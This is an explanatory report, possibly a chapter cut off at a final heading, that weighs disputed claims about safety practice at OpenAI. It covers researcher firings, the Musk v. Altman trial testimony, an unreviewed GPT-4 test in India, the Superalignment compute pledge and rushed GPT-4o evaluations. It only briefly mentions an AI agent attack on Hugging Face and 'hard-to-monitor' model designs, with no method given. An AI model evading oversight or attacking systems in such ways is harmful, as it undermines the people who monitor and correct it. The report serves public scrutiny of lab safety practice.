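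OpenAI first said that three unnamed people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). On October 9, just after the researchers published a letter, OpenAI's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints their statement in full.

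The company also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once. In the Journal's late October report, a spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI did not identify the policy, the information or the person who received it in any of these statements. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* noted after the Journal's report that the company still had not given details of the "pattern of misconduct".

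The researchers published their side on October 8 in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source for The Information. They argue they had reason not to leak, because the article damaged their work on an agreement between companies to limit hard-to-monitor designs. They write that Korbak followed OpenAI's policies on outside contacts as they stood, during an investigation for which the company was still developing the rules. They say Balesni kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

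OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired all say that the company never put its reasons in writing. Korbak wrote on X that someone at the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had written or when. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, quotes Balesni as calling the firing "pretextual". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)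 reports that he wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

### Where the accounts conflict

Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders, that they used Signal, or that Wang had access to the executive's mail. OpenAI said the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an outside group, which suggests that such sharing was part of its case. This gives some support to Korbak's claim about why he lost his job.

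OpenAI denies something slightly different from what the researchers allege. It says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but they complain at least as much that it punished them for working closely with outside evaluators. The researchers regard that work as part of their jobs, while the company could regard it as a breach of confidentiality.

Both sides could also be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that the company let him say so. The post is evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism, at least for a time, but also that its managers had a reason to want him gone.

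These are the main points in dispute, with the records that would help to decide them:

| Question | Relevant records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI's rules forbid at the time? | The written policies, and any guidance for the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI |
| What did Korbak and Balesni tell Greenblatt? | Slack and Signal messages, and the version of the proposal that Balesni shared | OpenAI has the Slack messages; Greenblatt may have the proposal; the Signal messages may be gone |
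| Had OpenAI approved Balesni's contacts? | His exchanges with managers, executives and board members | OpenAI and the people he wrote to |
| How did Wang use the executive's mail? | Access logs, her requests to IT and her message to the executive | OpenAI |
| Who was The Information's source? | The reporters' notes and messages | The Information, which has good reason to protect its source |
| Why did OpenAI fire the three? | The investigation report, decision-makers' messages and the handling of similar cases | OpenAI |

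OpenAI holds most of this material, but the Signal messages may be lost to everyone. When someone turns on disappearing messages, Signal deletes them from both phones after a set time and keeps no copy. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and many people who have done nothing wrong use it. But if the messages would have cleared him, he lost his best evidence when they were deleted.

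Greenblatt is the obvious witness, but he isn't disinterested, because OpenAI suspected him and METR has since hired him. He denies leaking confidential information to The Information, but that leaves open whether the researchers had given him any. METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had a legitimate reason to talk to him about that incident at least. METR declined to comment on the firings when NPR asked.

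Wang's part should be the easiest to check. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for "repeatedly" opening the executive's email, but she describes one accidental click on a sensitive message. The access logs might show how many messages she opened. But OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so its complaint presumably concerns something Wang did with it. Wang says she did not share what she read.

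If California law governs the researchers' employment, they can request copies of their personnel files, which the company normally has 30 days to supply. A file might include a stated reason for the dismissal, but the company could try to withhold an investigation report that its lawyers had commissioned.

In late October, House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared and why it justified firing them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. News coverage through November mentions no lawsuit by the researchers. Their claim that OpenAI fired them on a pretext is untested, as is OpenAI's claim of misconduct.

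One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators' access. This has not happened in the form they first described. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

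### Aschenbrenner's dismissal, April 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* cited a report by The Information that an internal investigation had preceded the firings. Nobody outside the company knew what the two had supposedly leaked.

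Aschenbrenner gave his side that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the leak was a pretext for punishing him after he complained to the board about the company's security. He had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman. thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only one side of the story and noted that OpenAI had not replied more than a week later. An OpenAI spokeswoman eventually told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

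His dispute is easier to judge in one respect, because he says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong. Anyone with a copy of the brainstorming document could assess how sensitive it was. If it was trivial, the pretext theory would look much stronger but still be unproven, because a company can sincerely overreact to a small breach. Korbak and Balesni say they don't know which document or message OpenAI objects to, so they can't publish it for others to judge.

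The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who discussed the 2026 firings believed the researchers, and thought OpenAI's record justified their suspicion. That record matters, especially the discovery that OpenAI had used equity to keep people quiet. Aschenbrenner's case is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is also untested. A company that aggressively hunts for leaks and employs many safety researchers with friends at outside organisations would probably have several disputes like these, whether or not its managers were using leaks as an excuse.

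### Why a lab might keep quiet

OpenAI gave two reasons for saying so little about the three researchers: it generally keeps employment matters private, and a "back and forth" would not resolve anything. Privacy is a decent reason in most cases, because an accusation of leaking could follow a researcher for years, and someone who has lost a job may not want her former employer to discuss it.

It doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the three no written reasons, since the company could have sent them privately, and Balesni publicly invited it to write to them directly. Fear of litigation is a better explanation. If the researchers sued for retaliation, a written reason would be evidence, and they could use any mistake in it to argue that the reason was false. If OpenAI publicly called someone a leaker and could not prove it, that person might sue for defamation.

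OpenAI also faces a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Anything the company says about how it ran the investigation in which Korbak took part could become evidence in that case too.

A lab may also withhold evidence for security reasons. To show that a researcher had leaked a model's design, OpenAI might have to confirm the design. OpenAI has some reason to fear leaks. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. That case is separate from the researchers' and isn't evidence about their conduct.

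Even an honest lab's reply may also mislead if it is partial. Suppose OpenAI published a single incriminating message. The researchers could reply that the messages around it changed its meaning, and if those had disappeared, nobody could check. Even if OpenAI published a long extract from its Slack, one party to the dispute would have chosen what to include. To clear itself convincingly, OpenAI would need to let someone both sides trusted, such as a retired judge, read the whole file and publish a conclusion. That would protect the company's designs and the researchers' privacy reasonably well. Bot Mutiny surveyed the coverage on October 11 and found no report of any outside review.

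### Disputes that end before anyone makes a finding

A former employee who can't get an answer may sue. In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, filed a lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX. He alleges that xAI fired him for repeatedly warning its leaders about the safety of its chatbot, Grok, and calling for stronger safeguards. iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he was due to discuss some of his concerns internally when his job ended. Calendar entries and messages could confirm that timing, which would support his account but not prove xAI's motive. As of June 11, xAI had not publicly answered the allegations in detail, and no court had tested them.

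Employees whose contracts require arbitration can't take this route. Instead, an arbitrator, often a retired judge or an employment lawyer, hears the evidence and issues a binding decision. The parties usually exchange fewer documents than they would in court, which makes arbitration cheaper and faster and gives a company with valuable secrets a reason to prefer it.

An arbitrator may discover exactly what happened, but the decision becomes public mainly if one of the parties asks a court to enforce it or throw it out. Courts throw out these decisions only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator's bias. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data about employment cases, including the employer's name, who won and the amount awarded. A journalist might learn from these data that a lab had lost to a former employee, but not whether the lab had skipped a safety test.

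Either kind of case can also end in a settlement, in which the company usually pays, the former employee gives up her claims, and the company admits nothing. Suppose a lab expects to spend $2 million defending itself against a false claim, and the claimant would accept $500,000. The lab has a good reason to pay, and an even better one if the claim is true and its own emails would prove it. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from the payment.

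Settlements often contain a confidentiality clause and sometimes a non-disparagement clause. California limits these terms in disputes about workplace harassment or discrimination, including retaliation against people who report either, but not in disputes about retaliation over AI safety. A former employee who settles can still make the reports that SB 53 protects, but the settlement can stop her from telling the public what she learned during the case.

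Nobody outside the labs can say how many departure disputes have ended in confidential settlements, because a settlement reached before any lawsuit may leave no public trace. If the parties settle after a lawsuit has begun, the complaint usually stays in the court file as an unproven allegation, and the company's internal records may never be filed.

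## What has court discovery confirmed?

If a dispute reaches a judge, the lab can no longer choose what to reveal. During discovery, each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, so an opponent can obtain emails and logs that the lab would never publish. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made public a co-founder's diary and the sworn testimony of several people who had run the company, but its first phase ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken any promise about safety.

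### How an internal record becomes public

Suppose a former OpenAI employee sues the company, and her lawyer wants the monthly usage records to test Leike's complaint about compute. If the case survives OpenAI's attempts to have it dismissed, the lawyer can send a written request, to which OpenAI normally has 30 days to respond. The records must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and useful enough to justify the cost of finding them. OpenAI might object that a dispute over an unpaid bonus has nothing to do with how it divides its computing power. If the lawyers cannot agree, a judge decides and may deny the request.

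If OpenAI produces the records, it sends them to the other side's lawyers, not to the court or the press. It can hold back confidential communications with its own lawyers. A company must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise it for destroying them.

Companies rarely hand over sensitive material without a protective order, a court order that limits who may see it. Under a typical order, each side marks its own documents as confidential and can restrict the most sensitive to the opposing side's outside lawyers and experts. If a competitor sues, its executives may never see those documents. A lawyer who gave one to a journalist would be violating the order. Many documents stay in the opposing lawyers' files because the lawyers find nothing in them that helps their client.

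The lawyer can also take a deposition, which is sworn, recorded questioning of a witness outside the courtroom. In federal court it normally lasts up to seven hours. She can show a manager his own emails and ask what he meant. The protective order can cover the transcript too.

Documents and transcripts from discovery usually enter the court's file only when one side attaches them to a filing, such as a request that the judge decide the case without a trial. The public has a general right to read court files, so a company that wants a page kept secret has to persuade the judge to seal it. In California's federal courts, sealing a document closely related to the merits of the case requires "compelling reasons". Protecting a trade secret can qualify, but avoiding embarrassment doesn't. The judge may later unseal the page or release it with parts blacked out. Each side attaches what helps its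 own argument, so even a fully unsealed file contains only a selection of the discovery material.

If the parties have not settled, the last step is the trial, where a lawyer can offer a document as an exhibit. If the judge accepts it as genuine and relevant, jurors see it, and reporters usually can too.

### What the court unsealed before the trial

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He first sued in February 2024 and filed the current case later that year. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded, while OpenAI called the suit sour grapes from the owner of a rival lab, xAI. OpenAI repeatedly tried to get the case thrown out, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent it to trial, remarking that "part of this is about whether a jury believes the people who will testify".

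The technology journalist Heath (2026) reported in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence early in 2026. They included parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, as well as excerpts from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the board members who voted to fire Altman in November 2023.

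One court exhibit is a diary in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" Under oath, he said that the mission was his primary consideration and that the money was secondary but "definitely mattered". The company can cite that testimony against anyone who uses the diary to argue that OpenAI's leaders wanted to get rich. Brockman presumably did not write the entry for an audience, which makes it better evidence of his motives than a press statement. It still doesn't show how far the money influenced any decision about safety.

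Toner's deposition is more useful because it describes something the board tried to do. Before it fired Altman, the board was considering several AI safety experts as new directors, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with the lawyer's suggestion that Altman had been dragging his feet, and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. The candidates he proposed generally had "more of a commercial startup background". The board's emails should show whom he proposed and when, but they might not show whether he was avoiding scrutiny or thought that a fast-growing company needed directors with business experience.

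More documents came out during the trial, and the first batches in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) are mostly emails from 2015 to 2018. In June 2015, Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the lab they were planning. That October he suggested a small safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he described bylaws requiring the directors' consent before the lab released technology that could endanger humanity. These emails are good evidence that Altman offered independent review of releases when he was seeking Musk's support. They don't prove that OpenAI made a binding promise, because the founders were still arguing about what sort of organisation to create.

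### What the witnesses said, and what they conceded

The trial opened in Oakland in the last week of April 2026, and testimony ended on May 13. Of the witnesses, Rosie Campbell was in the position most like that of the employees who have criticised OpenAI in public. She joined the company in 2021, worked on its AGI Readiness team, and left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she told the jury people used to talk about AGI and safety all the time, and that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization".

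Her testimony corroborates Leike's claim about "shiny products", since she was in a position to watch the change. It is still a judgement about culture, but she gave it under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge it. Under their questioning, she agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of money, but the Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her as saying that the huge amounts of computing power behind commercial products were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

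The lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This was awkward for Musk, but it doesn't contradict her account of OpenAI, which could have neglected safety and still done better than a competitor. Campbell had also signed the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. According to a court report carried by SarkariForms, she explained that she had feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Signing the letter therefore did not necessarily mean having confidence in Altman.

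McCauley's evidence came from her deposition. In the unsealed excerpt, a lawyer read out six incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the decision to fire Altman. She agreed to all of them, though she described the failure to add a safety expert to the board as something that "exacerbated our concerns". Three of the others involved the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review models before release:

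- Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not disclosed that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
- He had claimed that the legal department said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need review.

The remaining two were that Altman did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before releasing it, and that he misrepresented what McCauley had said about Toner's future on the board.

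This list complicates OpenAI's 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review, which said the board had not fired Altman out of concern about product safety. Both accounts could be true if the directors objected to what Altman told them about safety reviews but did not think the products were dangerous. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that missed or misreported safety reviews were among the board's reasons.

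McCauley's answers count as corroboration because she was a director at the time and spoke under oath. But the lawyer chose the words, and McCauley has an interest in defending a decision that led to her losing her board seat. On GPT-4 Turbo, she said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". If the screenshots show the legal department contradicting Altman, they would be stronger evidence for the claim than her memory.

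David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and one of Musk's paid experts, also testified about GPT-4 Turbo. He said no board should tolerate a chief executive who skipped a review and falsely claimed that none was needed. Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that this had happened, so his opinion adds nothing to the evidence that it did.

Toner told the jury by video that the board fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he then signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to save the company from destruction. He withdrew his support for the firing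 without saying that the memo was wrong. He also had money at stake, since a text message that the court unsealed suggests his vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time.

In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, though she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". That is mainly a complaint about management rather than safety. When she spoke of "catastrophic risk", she meant the risk that OpenAI would fall apart. Her testimony supports the claim that Altman misled colleagues, but people who cite it as a warning about dangerous AI are overstating it.

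Altman denied being dishonest, saying he had not been trying to deceive the board and regretted the "misunderstandings". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman replied that he was not aware of it in those words. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Molo had turned a report of what others told the board into a direct accusation. The judge reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts.

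OpenAI had its own safety witness, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse quotes him: "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He said about 200 people at the company worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he could speak about later conduct but not about the events leading to the firing or the period when Leike's team says it was short of resources.

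The testimony establishes that several of the most senior people at OpenAI told the board in 2023, or have said since, that Altman was not honest with them. These insiders corroborate one another even though they had different interests, and some of them wanted him to stay. No court has decided whether they were right.

### A verdict about timing

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations was two or three years, depending on the claim. OpenAI argued that Musk had long known about and supported its plans for a for-profit arm. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims.

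The jurors first had to decide whether each claim had been filed too late. They found that all of them had, so they never reached the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) explains. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, let alone whether it had skipped safety reviews or Altman had misled the board. The judge found substantial evidence for the verdict, but that finding also concerned the deadline.

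The jurors did not reach the merits, so the court neither cleared OpenAI's safety record nor found that OpenAI had done what Musk alleged. Musk came close to claiming the second when he wrote that there was "no question" his opponents had stolen a charity and that the only question was when. Had the jurors reached the merits, they would have ruled on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and OpenAI could have lost on both even if it had reviewed every model perfectly.

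Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He could not appeal immediately, because the judge had left his antitrust and competition claims for a second phase, and a party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over. On May 19 he asked her to issue a final judgment on the first phase alone. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the litigation, reports that as of August 10 she had not ruled on the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

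The second phase is unlikely to bring out much about safety, since it concerns OpenAI's dealings with investors and its computing and licensing deals with Microsoft. It may also end in a settlement, since Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator in July to try to resolve the whole dispute. The mediator has to tell the court whether the mediation took place and succeeded, but not what anyone said in it.

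### The GPT-4 test in India

The case also produced testimony about an incident that a former employee had made public two years earlier. Microsoft had commented on the incident before the trial, so readers can follow the claim and see what the lawsuit added.

In February 2023, while Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was drawing attention for its disturbing conversations with users, the company told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement did not mention GPT-4, and nobody had publicly alleged that GPT-4 was involved.

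Kokotajlo raised the allegation in June 2024, in the New York Times article that accompanied the "Right to Warn" letter. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He said Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval first, and that the board learned of the test through reports of Bing behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. His account was specific but second-hand, based on what colleagues had told him.

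Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. At this point the claim was untested and looked weak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft had denied Kokotajlo's one specific complaint.

After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its story. "After more research, we found that Bing did run a small flight," Shaw said, meaning a limited test. The test mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Shaw confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said that the board approved it later. The updated article by Roose (2024) includes both the denial and the confirmation, but some copies, such as the one in NZ Herald, include only the denial. Madhyamam,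 reporting on a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, says that Microsoft confirmed the test only after that investigation, although the company had confirmed it two years earlier.

Microsoft's admission settled the central facts. Shaw's denial had been specific enough for the company to check it against its own records and find it wrong.

McCauley's deposition, which became public in early 2026, added that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors about the test. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker account, McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The summary also says that Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice and that OpenAI's leadership did not know at the time. If Altman was still unaware of the test at that meeting, his silence was not concealment. Whether he knew matters more to the charge against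 him than anything else in the episode, and a dated message telling him about the test would settle it.

Campbell told the jury about the India test on May 7. She said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her testimony put the missed review on the record under oath, though Microsoft had conceded it long before. It also added an insider's estimate of how serious the lapse was, which was less alarming than Kokotajlo's description of the company as "reckless".

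| Part of the claim | When the article first appeared | After Microsoft's correction | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India | Untested | Admitted by Microsoft | Admitted, and corroborated by Campbell |
| The safety board had not reviewed it first | Untested | Admitted by Microsoft | Admitted, and corroborated by Campbell |
| The safety board then did nothing to stop the wider rollout | Untested | Untested, though Microsoft said approval came later | Corroborated in general terms by another former OpenAI researcher |
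| Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors | Not in the article | Not in the article | Corroborated by McCauley |

The researcher in the third row is Jacob Hilton, who told the New Yorker, not the court, that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Kokotajlo was right about the part of his account that anyone has been able to check. The incident is weaker evidence for his broader charge that OpenAI was racing recklessly, because Microsoft ran the test. OpenAI's share of the blame depends on how it responded when it found out, and the public evidence of that is still a few people's recollections.

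### Why the case could not test more

The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* quotes Gonzalez Rogers telling the lawyers before testimony began, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Safety came up anyway, mostly because Musk's lawyers argued that it was part of the charitable mission. That let them ask whether OpenAI had followed its own review process, but gave them little reason to ask whether the tests were any good or whether a particular model was safe to release.

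Musk was also a poor advocate for the former employees' cause. He said that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk and agreed that xAI has the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 for suggesting that Musk's own plan to race towards AGI was unsafe. Musk's lawyer made sure the jury heard that Achiam holds more than $50 million of OpenAI equity.

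A plaintiff's motives influence which documents come out in discovery, though not whether documents such as Brockman's diary are genuine. Musk's case was about who had promised him what and who would control the company, so the early exhibits are largely about money and control. A plaintiff with a different grievance might have asked for the safety board's minutes, or for the compute records needed to verify Leike's complaint.

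Few former employees could afford a similar case. Schizer, just one expert on one side, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000. Kokotajlo estimated that his OpenAI equity, which was most of his net worth, was worth only about five times as much. Musk could also wait more than two years between first suing and reaching a trial. An employee with a strong retaliation claim may find a lawyer who will work for a share of the winnings, and a state can pay for its own litigation, as California is doing over the Hugging Face attack. But a former employee who only believes that her lab misled the public may have no legal claim.

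Such a person can still try to contribute to someone else's case. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked Gonzalez Rogers to accept a "friend of the court" brief, which lets people outside a case offer the judge information or arguments. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard represented the group, which included Kokotajlo, Hilton and Campbell. According to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, they argued that OpenAI was abandoning the nonprofit mission that had drawn them to the company.

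One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added his own declaration, in which he said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's old exit agreements. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won, so his sincerity is easy to credit. The declaration still doesn't settle what Altman knew, because an employee who received Altman's assurances may not have seen what Altman had read. OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusation.

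A brief of this kind is easy to file, but the people who file it gain no right to demand documents from the company and are not cross-examined on it. Campbell was cross-examined when she testified a year later. Her account is more useful now because it includes the points on which OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree.

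## What do leaks and The OpenAI Files confirm?

Few former employees' claims reach court, so most of the checking falls to journalists. A reporter can talk to people who would never sue and can publish within days, but cannot force anyone to hand over documents or answer questions. Much of what the public knows about safety work inside frontier labs therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity.

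### How reporters test an insider's claim

A document is the best thing a source can offer. A reporter can ask several people for copies and compare them, as with OpenAI's exit papers. She can also show the company the text and ask whether it disputes the wording. Documents about safety decisions are harder to get because fewer people have them and a lab may be able to trace the leak.

If there is no document, the reporter looks for several people with direct knowledge. News stories often describe them as "familiar with the matter", which can mean that they were in the meeting or only heard about it secondhand. The reporter usually knows their names and can ask how they know. Readers see only the number of sources and have to trust the reporter's judgement of each one.

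Before publishing, a reporter asks the company for a response. The company can then give its side, and sometimes its reply settles the matter, because a spokesman who wants to correct one detail may concede the rest.

Three unnamed sources may not be three witnesses, because one of them may be the person who first complained and may have told the story to the other two. Suppose an employee who passes on such a claim is mistaken one time in five. If three employees each saw the event and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong only once in 125 times. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, all three will be wrong one time in five, the same as a single source. Colleagues on a small team usually fall somewhere in between, because they saw some of the events themselves and heard about the rest from each other.

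### The promise of 20 percent

Four days after Leike complained on X that his team had been short of compute, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI had never come close to giving the Superalignment team the compute it had promised. He cited about half a dozen sources who knew how the team worked and who said they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

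The sources said that OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. They said that leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests, that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

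Refused requests normally leave messages behind, and quarterly budgets leave spreadsheets. Kahn cited neither, so his report corroborates Leike but doesn't confirm his account with records. Five sources said the shortage had worsened after the fight over Altman's firing in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost its most influential advocate. One said the team had been short from the start. This disagreement is mildly reassuring, because people repeating one story would probably have agreed on when the trouble began. Still, nobody who had turned down a request explained why, and there may have been reasons that the team never heard.

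It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. The company had pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate this. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Nearly two years later, according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If that figure measures the same thing, it is far below the first two readings but matches the third almost exactly. It could therefore mean that OpenAI broke its promise, or that it started slowly on one it still meant to keep. The second explanation is generous, since OpenAI broke up the team after less than a year. But the four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI says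 the pledge covered safety work across the whole company, for which it has not published figures. The claim that it broke the pledge therefore remains untested.

Other outlets soon repeated Kahn's story, but neither Quartz nor Shacknews added a witness. Quartz credited Kahn's unnamed sources. Shacknews' *OpenAI reportedly failed to keep promise to control potentially dangerous AI* attributed the account to "sources at the company", although Kahn had not said that all of them still worked there.

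### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. In the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, three unnamed people said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

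The Post got much more information from OpenAI than Kahn had. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week and called the timing "squeezed". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners but said it would allow more time in future. OpenAI has therefore admitted the central fact, and the only dispute is whether one week was enough.

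The representative made a reasonable case that it was enough. His team had held "dry runs" for a few weeks beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan makes the party look less reckless than the quotation suggests.

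But the fallback would help only if a hurried week was long enough to reveal a problem. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, an earlier and less capable model, and some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months, according to an unnamed person cited by Windows Central. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), however, describes more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, who had access for several months before deployment. That is compatible with the Post's account, which was about the evaluations for catastrophic risk. An outside evaluator could help settle the argument by repeating those evaluations on the same version of the model with more time. If the longer tests found nothing new, the week was probably sufficient in this case.

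Many of the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass. They complained that OpenAI had treated a new safety procedure as an afterthought, which could be true even if the model was harmless. The Post also quoted William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work before launches. Saunders had resigned in February, before these tests, so his account supports a pattern but cannot corroborate this case.

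The remark about failing at the process spread more widely than the representative's defence. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* and The Verge both repeated it, and Windows Central did so the following year. All three outlets quoted the same sentence from the same anonymous person.

### The breach that OpenAI kept quiet

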